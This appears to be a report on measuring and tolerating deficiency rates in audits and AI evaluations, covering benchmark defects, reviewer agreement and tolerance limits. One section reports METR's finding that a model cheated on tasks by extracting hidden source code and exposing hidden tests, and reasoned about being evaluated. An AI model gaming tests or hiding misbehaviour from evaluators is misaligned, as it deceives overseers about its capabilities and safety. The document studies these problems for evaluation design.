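The hiring audits show how much a rate depends on the unit counted. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. When they counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets of results, only 23% of the sets had one. Both figures describe the tools' results, not faults in the audits, but the choice of unit would affect a count of faults in the same way.

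It's easy to confuse a share of ratios with a share of reports. Gerchick and colleagues report that Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios from 13 reports, and that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. *Applied and Filtered* appears to describe the same result as 96% of posted audits. The other 4%, about 15 ratios, could in principle all come from one report or be spread across all 13. The share of reports with a ratio of 0.8 or below could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 100%.

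Overseers also have to decide whether to count the same work twice. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that reports posted by different employers sometimes contained identical results, probably from one underlying analysis. The law allows this, since an auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose four of ten reports share one deficient analysis and the other six each rest on a separate, sound one. The deficiency rate is 40% by report and 14% (one in seven) by analysis. The rate by report better describes how often employers relied on deficient work, and the rate by analysis how often auditors produced it.

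### Moving the threshold

Suppose the fictional overseer reviews 40 audits and grades each one by its most serious fault. The last column of the table gives the deficiency rate if the overseer counts faults of that row's grade or worse as material.

| Most serious fault in the audit (fictional) | Audits | Rate if this and worse faults count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | – |
| A slip in the records, such as a mislabelled chart | 12 | 65% |
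| A gap in the evidence for a minor finding | 8 | 35% |
| Too little evidence for the main conclusion | 4 | 15% |
| A main conclusion that proved wrong | 2 | 5% |

The overseer could publish 65%, 35%, 15% or 5% from the same 40 files. The 15% figure is closest to the rate under the evidence test, provided the two wrong conclusions also lacked support when the auditors issued them.

A reviewer's strictness can have the same effect as a change in the written threshold. If a stricter reviewer decided that four of the eight minor gaps undermined the main conclusion, the 15% would become 25%. This effect is largest when many cases fall just below the threshold, so an overseer should publish the number of audits in each grade as well as the final rate.

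Gerchick and colleagues' counts from real audits show how widely the rate can vary. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires its disclosure. In 54%, they found an impact ratio above one, which is impossible under the law's definition because each group should be compared with the most selected group. In 3.4%, they could not identify the auditor. An overseer that treated a missing date as material would report a rate of at least 86% for these audits, which most people would probably think too harsh.

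### Checking the reviewers

An overseer can test its reviewers by having two of them read the same audits separately. Suppose they each read 40 audits. One flags six as deficient and the other flags eight, including four that the first also flagged. They agree on those four and on the 30 that neither flagged, for a total of 34 out of 40, or 85%.

That sounds better than it is, because two reviewers who clear most audits will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

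κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of files on which the reviewers would agree if each flagged the same number as before but picked them at random. Here it is (6/40 × 8/40) + (34/40 × 32/40), or 71%, so kappa is 0.14 ÷ 0.29, about 0.48. Kappa is one for perfect agreement and zero for agreement no better than chance.

For New York, kappa depends on how many companies had the 17 potential violations the state found, and on whether the city's one company was among them. If it was, and the state found problems at 17 companies, the two offices agreed on half of the 32, with a kappa of 0.06. If the state found problems at only five, including that one, the offices agreed on 88%, but kappa would still be just 0.30, so agreement was poor in either case.

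Two readings can also be used to roughly estimate how many deficient audits both reviewers missed. In the fictional example, the second reviewer flagged four of the six files that the first had flagged, so the second seems to catch about two-thirds of deficient audits. If the second reviewer's eight files are two-thirds of the total, there are about 12 deficient audits, two more than the ten the pair found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

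This estimate is valid only if neither reviewer raises false alarms and they miss faults independently. The second condition is often unrealistic. If neither reviewer thinks to ask why an AI auditor read only two weeks of logs, both will wrongly clear the audit. Agreement between reviewers with the same training and checklist is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Reviewers may settle a disagreement by discussing it, but the overseer should record their first answers because the consensus alone would not show how often they disagreed.

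Re-performance, in which a reviewer repeats part of the auditor's work, is a more demanding check. The easiest kind is redoing the arithmetic. In some of the hiring audits, Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. All three figures were in the same table, so a reviewer could find these errors with only a calculator.

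A reviewer has to check where an audit's data came from to know whether it was suitable. If an auditor tested a hiring tool on random scores, a reviewer who recalculated the ratios from those scores would get the same results. The summaries that employers must publish may not contain enough detail to trace the scores to their source.

A reviewer of an AI evaluation can rescore the model's saved answers or run the model again. Suppose an evaluator reported that a model solved 10 of 100 tasks. If a reviewer rescores the same answers and counts 14 solved, at least one of them probably made a mistake, or they used different marking standards. If the model solves 14 in a new run, the difference may be due only to chance, so rescoring is usually the better check on the original work. Running the model again is more useful for testing whether a conclusion holds under different settings.

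Because re-performance is expensive, an overseer will probably have to limit it to a few audits, and it should choose some of these at random from the audits its reviewers cleared. Suppose reviewers correctly flag six of 40 audits and clear the other 34. The overseer re-performs ten of the 34 and finds that one was deficient. That suggests reviewers missed about three deficient audits among the 34, which would raise the deficiency rate from 15% to roughly 23%. But ten audits is a very small sample. The 95% interval for the share of cleared audits that are deficient runs from about 2% to 40%, so the reviewers may have missed as few as one deficient audit or more than a dozen.

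## Defect rates found in AI evaluations

No one seems to have redone a random sample of AI safety evaluations. Several teams have instead checked benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that many evaluations use. A question or task, called an item, is defective if its result misleads people about the model, for example because the official answer is wrong.

The share of defective items in a benchmark does not measure how often evaluations are deficient. An evaluator can reach a sound conclusion even if ten of a benchmark's 500 questions are bad, and can reach an unsupported one even if every question is good. In addition, the best-known checks for defective items cover capability tests, which measure what a model can do, rather than safety tests, which measure how it behaves.

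### Coding tasks

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real software bug and the code as it was before the fix. The model writes its own fix without seeing the tests and succeeds only if the fix passes all of them. OpenAI assembled the benchmark's 500 tasks in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, three per task, to remove unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that a second check found material issues in 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any problem they flagged. An issue counted as material only if it made the task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

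In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for requirements missing from the description. One of these tasks comes from a code change that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

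If the engineers were right about all 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is defective. The rate is higher if any of the other 362 tasks are faulty. Those tasks are probably better on average, because models usually solve them and an impossible task is hard to solve. But some may have tests so lenient that they pass bad fixes. Such faults make models look better than they are, and checking only the tasks that a model fails will miss most of them.

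All 82 had also got past the three engineers who reviewed each task in 2024, so even a careful review can miss many faults.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. By July it had checked that one too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were found to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

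The two reviews covered the same 286 tasks, so the gap between 27.4% and 34.1% comes from the reviewers and how they judged. They differed most over lenient tests, which the engineers named as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could look at the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither review covered the tasks the filter had cleared. If one in 20 of those is also broken, the rate would be about three percentage points higher.

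A model can still pass some of the tasks that the engineers called broken. The best pass rate on the benchmark was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers called 249 tasks broken, which left 482 others, so the model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests probably explain many of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed what the hidden tests required or seen the answer in training.

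OpenAI found evidence of such leaks in SWE-bench Verified. It had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Reviewers who read only the task and its tests would not find a leak, because the task may be sound.

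OpenAI sells some of the models these benchmarks test, so it benefits when people blame the benchmark for a model's failures. But it published examples of the faulty tests, which anyone can check, and its findings about leaks also cast doubt on its own models' scores.

### Maths problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which introduced the problem set, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

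Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Human reviewers then went through the benchmark. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in the June update, a total of 147 out of 350 (42%). The rate was 43% in the three easier tiers (128 of 300) and 38% in the hardest (19 of 50).

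The 2024 estimate came from a random sample, so biased selection doesn't explain why it was so low. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI's announcement did not give the sample size, but if 42% of the problems had errors and reviewers caught them all, the probability of finding at most one flawed problem in a sample of even 20 would be about 3 in 10,000.

More likely, the 2024 reviewers missed errors. If both reviews had covered the same problems and used the same threshold, the first would have caught only about one faulty problem in eight. That estimate may be too low, because Epoch AI has added problems since then and the 42% may include errors too small to count as fatal. Still, a typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who doesn't re-solve the problem can easily overlook a wrong answer. AI systems now make re-solving problems much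 cheaper.

The errors also undermine a conclusion Epoch AI had drawn from the benchmark. It had estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of the problems. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard. But if 42% of the problems had errors, the faulty ones could in principle include every problem the models failed to solve. Some of the errors were surely in problems that models did solve, so a few of the unsolved ones may really have been too hard, but it was no longer possible to tell from the data how many.

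### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues report that they first put each question to several leading AI models and kept it only if the models failed. About 13,000 questions got through, and reviewers with graduate degrees helped to improve them and select the best. A $500,000 prize fund gave contributors a good reason to write questions that models would get wrong.

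A filter like this concentrates errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have a wrong official answer. The models can solve 80% of the other 950, so only 190 sound questions get through. Nearly all of the 50 bad ones also get through, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21% before expert review. OpenAI concentrated faults in the same way when it checked the coding tasks that o3 failed, though it was trying to find them.

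FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools for scientists, concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading. It compared the answers with published research, using both human experts and its own tools. The experts who had reviewed the exam's questions were poorly placed to catch the errors. They spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

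The benchmark's team responded by reviewing some biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disagreed on about 18%. The gap between this figure and FutureHouse's 29% comes largely from a counting rule. When the team counted every question to which even one expert objected, a rule it considered close to FutureHouse's, its rate rose to 25%, which accounts for seven of the 11 percentage points.

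The other four points of the gap could be chance, as FutureHouse's margin of error was 3.7 points. The reviews also covered different questions, since FutureHouse left out those with images and the team included those on health. FutureHouse looked for published evidence against an answer, while the team measured disagreement among experts, who may dispute an answer for reasons that no paper mentions.

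Neither figure is a count of proven errors, because when experts disagree, the official answer may be wrong or the question may have no single right answer. Both are defects by the standard of Phan and colleagues, who promise questions with unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. This is a reason to take the 25% at least as seriously as the 18%.

These errors had little effect on scores while models were doing badly. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, the highest score is GPT-5's 25.3%. The errors matter more as scores rise. If 29% of the chemistry and biology answers are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 71% on those questions, and a model that scored much higher would be reproducing the mistakes.

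The table compares the four benchmarks. The last column assumes that the reviewers were right about every defect and that the items they did not examine have no defects.

| Benchmark | Items examined closely | Defective share of those | Lowest share for the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which one model often failed | 59% | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, which a filter flagged | 70% (agents) or 87% (engineers) | 27% or 34% |
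| FrontierMath, 2026 | All 350 | 42% | 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Chemistry and biology questions without images | 29% (FutureHouse) | About 5% |

The figure for Humanity's Last Exam is low because chemistry, biology and medicine make up only about 18% of its questions. FutureHouse's check did not cover the 41% that are maths. FrontierMath has the highest figure in the last column partly because Epoch AI reviewed the whole benchmark, so FrontierMath may not be the worst of the four.

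### From defective items to a deficient evaluation

A simple formula shows how defective items affect a score:

expected score = a × (1 − b) + g × b

Here b is the share of items that are defective, a is the share of sound items the model can solve, and g is the share of defective items it passes anyway.

If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a model that can solve 90% of the others scores 63%. If its developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 70%, the developer will wrongly decide that this one doesn't need them, and the evaluation has a material deficiency. If the evaluator concludes only that the model can do at least half of such tasks, the score is good enough evidence despite the faulty tasks.

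In a safety evaluation, faults that lower scores are more dangerous than faults that raise them, because they make a model look less capable of causing harm. OpenAI uses its coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. The company acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

Comparisons between models are more robust, as long as all the models fail the defective items. They become unreliable when one model was trained on the answers. Suppose 30% of the tasks are defective. Model A solves 85% of the sound tasks and none of the defective ones, so it scores 59.5%. Model B solves only 75% of the sound tasks, but it passes 80% of the defective ones because it memorized answers during training. It scores 76.5%, so an evaluator would rank the weaker model first.

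Checking a benchmark's items one by one would not reveal faults in its design. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) examined construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only about 16% compared models using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, which readers need to tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance.

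The other 84% are not necessarily deficient. Some report differences too large to be due to chance, and a benchmark without an error estimate can still be useful to an evaluator who calculates one. Bean and colleagues also did not review the evaluations that people later ran with these benchmarks.

### How METR scored a model that cheated

How an evaluator scores answers can matter even more than the quality of the questions. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

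Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids, so some cheating also exposes a fault in the test. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

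METR calculated the result in three ways.

| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a result of 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. A result of more than 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would put Sol far ahead of both. The two results come from the same answers and differ only in the scoring rule.

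All three rules for scoring cheating attempts have drawbacks. Counting them as failures probably understates Sol's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes probably overstates it, because a model that finds the answer in a hidden file has not shown that it can do the work. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

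As with the missing applicants in New York's hiring audits, the two extreme assumptions show how much the result could vary. Sol's position relative to other models differed between them, so an evaluator who published only the 11.3-hour figure would not have had enough evidence to rank Sol by it.

METR avoided this by publishing all three numbers and warning that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

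That seems a reasonable way to handle a failed measurement. But a reviewer would want to see the developer's other scores, because the conclusion now depends heavily on them. If those scores came from benchmarks with as many faults as SWE-bench Pro, they would be weaker evidence than they look.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

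### Safety tests

The checks of coding, maths and science questions do not show how often safety tests are defective. No one seems to have published a comparable count of defects for a major test of whether models refuse harmful requests, deceive people or evade controls.

Counting defects in a refusal test would involve more judgement than counting them in a maths test. A maths answer is normally right or wrong, but reviewers of a refusal test have to decide whether each request is harmful and whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. Suppose a test has 100 requests labelled harmful, but ten are harmless. A model that sensibly answers those ten will look less safe than it is. If the scoring software also counts any reply that begins with an apology as a refusal, a model that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions will look safer than it is. The two faults could cancel out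 in the total score, and a reviewer who looked only at the total would then miss both.

Even a safety test with no defective items can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. METR saw substantial signs that Sol was aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. It found Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring because the misbehaviour was easy to see, which suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't settle whether a model is doing this, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

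No developer or government institute seems to publish the share of its own safety evaluations that it later found invalid. OpenAI has come close for capability tests: it gave up one coding benchmark and then its replacement within about five months, and explained why. These two cases don't establish a rate, because the public doesn't know how many evaluations OpenAI relies on or has re-examined. METR's account of Sol is also a single case, and organisations that disclose their failed measurements may not be typical.

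A developer could estimate the defect rate of its safety evaluations by listing every one it used in release decisions over a year and having outsiders re-examine a random sample.

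## How much failure a programme tolerates

After measuring a deficiency rate, an overseer still has to decide whether it is too high. If the fictional overseer learns that 14% of its 200 audits have a material deficiency, it could leave the auditors alone, order them to improve, or tell people to stop relying on the audits. The overseer sets a tolerance by deciding in advance which rate would make it act.

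### Four limits that are easy to confuse

An AI audit programme might use four different limits, and people easily mistake one for another. The examples in the table are fictional.

| Limit | What it applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable error rate | The records or systems that an auditor tests | The auditor accepts a developer's incident log if no more than 5% of incidents are missing from it |
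| Severity threshold | A fault in one audit | Too little evidence for the main conclusion counts as material, but a mislabelled chart does not |
| Tolerance | All the audits in a programme | The overseer acts if more than 20% of audits have a material deficiency |
| Improvement target | The change in the deficiency rate over time | The overseer wants the rate to fall from 14% to 10% within four years |

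The tolerable error rate of 5% applies to faults by the developer. An auditor who finds that 2% of incidents are missing from the log and accepts it may have done a good audit. If 12% are missing and the auditor still accepts the log, the audit has a material deficiency. The 5% limit has no bearing on how many deficient audits the overseer should tolerate.

A programme can miss its improvement target and stay within its tolerance, for example if its rate of deficient audits falls only from 14% to 12%. Another could beat its target by cutting its rate from 40% to 30% and still have far more deficient audits than its overseer accepts.

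A tolerance also needs a consequence. If an overseer does nothing when the rate passes 20%, then 20% was never its tolerance.

### Limits based on past results

The easiest way to set a limit is to start from what auditors have already achieved. In 2015, nine national regulators within the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) agreed with the six largest audit networks on a goal of cutting the share of inspected audits with at least one finding by at least a quarter in four years. The networks missed that target (IFIAR, 2020) and then a second one (IFIAR, 2024). A third runs until 2027, and IFIAR's latest survey shows the rate rising.

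| Period | Starting rate | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 39% | 29% or less | 31% |
| 2019–2023 | 32% | 24% or less | 30% |
| 2023–2027 | 32% | 24% or less | 35% in 2025 |

The first target covered nine regulators, the second about half of IFIAR's members, and the third every member that takes part in the survey. The change in coverage between the first two targets is probably why the first period ended at 31% and the second began at 32%.

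A target of this kind depends on the starting rate. If the networks had started at 60%, the same rule would have given them a target of 45%, which they could meet while still auditing poorly. The third target is the same as the second, with the deadline moved from 2023 to 2027. Meeting it would require the rate to fall by 11 points in two years, whereas in the best period so far it fell by eight points in four years.

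IFIAR's targets call for improvement but don't set a maximum tolerated level of failure. When the networks missed the second target, IFIAR said it was disappointed and told them to find out why. Its members can refer individual findings for enforcement in their own countries, but the missed target did not oblige them to do so.

The UK's FRC instead set a fixed target. According to its *FTSE 350 audits improved with further action needed to deliver consistent improvement* (2017), at least 90% of the audits it reviewed at the 350 largest listed companies should need no more than limited improvements by 2018/19. The share had risen from 70% to 77% and then 81%, a pace that would have brought it to 92% by then. But it fell to 73% and was 75% in the target year, and no audit firm reached 90%.

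The FRC responded by extending the 90% target to all the audits it inspected in 2019/20 and announcing a 100% target from 2020/21 (FRC, 2019). The FRC reported that 71% of the 103 audits it reviewed in 2020/21 met the standard. A 100% target is very hard to meet, even for excellent auditors. If only 1% of all audits were below standard, a random sample of 103 would still include at least one of them about 64% of the time.

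The FRC's actions in 2019 are a better guide to what it would tolerate. Every firm had missed the target and promised improvements, but the FRC took further action on only a few. It increased its scrutiny of Grant Thornton, where the share of acceptable audits had dropped from 75% to 50%, and demanded prompt action from PwC, whose score for the largest listed companies had dropped from 84% to 65%. It also kept KPMG under extra scrutiny even though KPMG's results had improved. The FRC apparently tolerated scores well below 90%, and what it tolerated seems to have depended on each firm's history as well as its latest score.

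An overseer of AI audits would have no past results on which to base a target. It could measure the deficiency rate in its first year and ask auditors to cut it by a quarter, but that would treat the first year's rate as a reasonable starting point.

### A limit set by law

Legislators can also set the limit. US federal agencies must estimate the share of their spending that goes to improper payments, such as benefits paid to people who don't qualify. The law, published on GovInfo, requires an improper payment rate "of less than 10 percent" for each programme with a published estimate. The estimates also include payments without enough documents to show whether they were proper, which resembles the evidence test for audits.

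The table shows five of the programmes in *Improper Payments* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Programme | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned Income Tax Credit | 27.8% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 27.3% |
| Emergency Conservation Program (farm disasters) | 13.5% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 45.2% |
| Veterans' purchased long-term care | 72.8% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 13.5% |
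| Foster Grandparent Program | 19.3% | 23.7% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| Title I school grants | 14.8% | 35.7% | 0% | Not reported |

An agency that breaks the limit must send Congress a list of its failing programmes and its plans for fixing them. If a programme fails two years in a row, the agency must also propose further measures to the White House budget office, which can make the agency commit more money to the problem. After three or four years of failure, the agency must send Congress more reports. GAO found that six of the seven agencies it examined had not sent all the yearly information the law requires for 2024, and it partly blamed unclear guidance from the budget office.

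The consequences of exceeding this limit are mostly reports and plans. Six programmes, including the first three in the table, exceeded 10% in all four years. A pass or fail result also does not show how much a programme's rate has changed. The veterans' programme cut its rate by more than four-fifths while the farm programme's more than tripled, yet both failed four times.

The Foster Grandparent Program's estimated rate was 9.9% in 2023, just under the limit, and back up to 17.6% a year later. Its payments may have improved and then got worse, but when a limit applies to the estimate alone, some programmes will pass or fail by chance.

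The 0% for Title I grants is more worrying. The Department of Education attributed the figure to its own improvements, and officials said the earlier high rates came almost entirely from payments whose status was unknown. Its inspector general found the estimate unreliable because of problems with the sampling and the calculation. These may have been honest mistakes, but a fixed limit gives every agency a reason to prefer methods that produce a low figure. If lawmakers set a maximum deficiency rate for AI audits, someone other than the auditors or developers should probably measure the actual rate.

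### Weighing missed faults against the cost of reviews

US agencies must try to recover overpayments through special audits, but only when that is cost-effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments*. The government thus accepts some errors because recovering the money would cost more than it brought in. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed similar reasoning in *M-21-19*, which is meant to let agencies spend less time on low-value compliance work.

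An overseer of audits can make the same comparison. Let p be the chance that an audit is deficient, s the reviewers' sensitivity, L the average harm from a deficient audit that nobody catches, and r the cost of a review. A review prevents harm worth s × p × L on average, so it is worth its cost when:

p > r ÷ (s × L)

Suppose a review costs $30,000, reviewers catch 80% of deficient audits, and each one they miss does $250,000 of harm. Reviews break even when the share of audits that are deficient is 30,000 ÷ (0.8 × 250,000), or 15%. In the fictional programme, it would pay to review the high-risk audits, 30% of which are deficient, but not the ordinary ones, 10% of which are. If a missed deficiency did $1 million of harm, the break-even rate would be under 4%, and the overseer should review every audit.

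The advantage of this method over past results or a flat 10% is that the tolerance depends on what is at stake. Its inputs are hard to know, though, and the formula leaves out some effects. Auditors who expect reviews tend to be more careful, which makes each review more valuable, while false alarms reduce that value by taking up auditors' time and money. An overseer that followed the formula strictly would also never review ordinary audits, so it would not notice if their deficiency rate rose from 10% to 25%. A few random reviews of ordinary audits are worth doing just to check that p is still low.

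### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers use acceptance sampling to decide whether to take a delivery of parts without testing every one. They test a random sample and accept the delivery if the number of failures is no higher than a limit they set beforehand. An overseer could treat a year of audits the same way, by reviewing 20 at random and accepting the programme if at most one has a material deficiency. If the true rate is p and the population is large, the chance of passing is:

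(1 − p)²⁰ + 20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹

The first term is the chance of finding no deficient audits, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. The table shows the result for several true rates and for stricter and looser versions of the rule.

| True deficiency rate | Passes if none of 20 fails | Passes if at most one fails | Passes if at most two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 98% | Over 99% |
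| 5% | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% | 68% |
| 20% | 1% | 7% | 21% |

If the rule allows one failure, a programme with a true failure rate of 5% passes 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% passes 7% of the time. The rule therefore stops most bad programmes but also fails about a quarter of fairly good ones. Allowing a second failure would let more of the good programmes pass, but also three times as many of the bad ones.

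The overseer can reduce both mistakes at once only by reviewing more audits. If it reviewed 60 and allowed six failures, the 5% programme would pass 97% of the time and the 20% programme would pass 3% of the time.

Acceptance sampling has the advantage of requiring the overseer to state how often it is willing to accept a bad batch and how often it is willing to reject a good one. IFIAR's reduction targets and the 10% limit on improper payments don't require this.

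The overseer needs 29 clean reviews in a row to show with 95% confidence that the true rate of material deficiencies is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%.

There are so few large frontier developers that an overseer might have only ten audits a year to review. At that pace, 29 clean reviews would take three years and 59 would take six, and the overseer would have to assume that the quality of auditors' methods stayed about the same throughout. Even the EU's programme of platform audits is small compared with these sample sizes. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 platforms and search engines.

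The overseer needs fewer reviews if it wants to judge only one year's audits. If there were 23 audits, and the overseer reviewed 14 at random and found none deficient, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the 23 were deficient. If there were only ten audits, it would have to review every one, because a single deficient audit would make the rate 10%.

### Comparing a rate with the tolerance

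Suppose the fictional overseer sets a tolerance of 20% and, as before, reviews 30 high-risk audits and 10 ordinary ones. With the expected results, the raw rate is 25%, which is over the tolerance, and the weighted rate is 14%, which is under it. The overseer should use the weighted rate because the tolerance applies to all 200 audits. Using the raw rate would penalise the programme for the overseer's decision to review mostly high-risk audits.

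In some programmes, it makes little difference whether inspectors choose high-risk or lower-risk audits. In 2025/26 the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits to its inspections of the six largest UK firms, which allowed it to compare them with the high-risk ones, and it found no significant difference in quality.

The weighted rate is also uncertain. Its standard error in this example is 7.4 percentage points, so the upper limit with 95% confidence is about 14 + 1.645 × 7.4, or 26%. The overseer can't rule out a true rate above 20%, even though the best estimate is 14%.

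The overseer therefore has to decide whether a programme passes unless the evidence shows a rate above 20%, or fails unless the evidence shows a rate below 20%. This programme passes easily under the first rule and fails under the second. It would probably fail the second even if the overseer divided its 40 reviews between the two groups in the way that gives the most precise estimate. About 60 reviews, divided in proportion to the size of each group, would usually be just enough for it to pass. The stricter rule seems right where deficient audits are dangerous, but an overseer that adopts it has to pay for enough reviews to give good auditors a fair chance of passing.

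A programme can also pass overall while its most important part fails. In this programme, 30% of the high-risk audits are deficient, well above the tolerance, but the much more numerous ordinary audits bring the overall rate below it. An overseer could avoid this by setting a separate tolerance for each group, lower for the high-risk audits.

### Materiality in EU platform audits

The EU's rules for auditing large online platforms show how hard it is to set a limit within a single audit. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU must pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors should do the work.

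The regulation defines a "materiality threshold" as the point beyond which a platform's deviations or misstatements, alone or together, "would reasonably affect the audit findings, conclusions and opinions". This threshold is closest to the tolerable error rate because it concerns the platform's faults. The definition contains no number and is nearly circular, since a deviation matters if it would change the conclusion, but the auditor can't reach a conclusion without knowing which deviations matter. Illinois's standard of substantial compliance leaves auditors a similar choice about which deviations matter.

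Auditors have to work out the threshold from the rest of their method. Before testing, the platform gives them the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and they base their criteria on those. They then assess the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about each obligation, which depends on how likely the platform is to breach it, how likely the platform's controls are to miss the breach, and how likely the auditors are to miss it. For products built on large language models, such as a platform's chatbot, auditors should first judge whether the platform's controls are suitable and then choose their tests based on that judgment. They may test a sample, but they must justify its size and how they chose it.

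Suppose a platform has to explain each removal of a post to its author. An auditor checks 100 random removals and finds three without an explanation. The platform seems to comply if the auditor tolerates an error rate of 5%, but not if the auditor tolerates only 1%. The 95% confidence interval for three in 100 runs from about 1% to 8.5%, so the auditor would need a larger sample even to conclude that the rate is under 5%. If the platform removes a million posts a day, even a 1% error rate leaves 10,000 removals a day unexplained.

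An audit's result can depend on the platform's own benchmark. If a platform aims to explain 95% of removals, an auditor might find that it meets this benchmark but think the benchmark is too low. The Commission wants the conclusion in such a case to be "positive with comments". A platform with lax benchmarks could therefore receive positive conclusions, and readers would have to read the comments to learn that the auditor disagreed with the benchmarks.

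Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examines the first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024. She argues that the Commission demanded a high level of assurance without giving auditors benchmarks for judging it, so they had to settle the ambiguities themselves. Most used ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, but the auditors of X and Wikipedia did not. She found that this difference makes the conclusions hard to compare.

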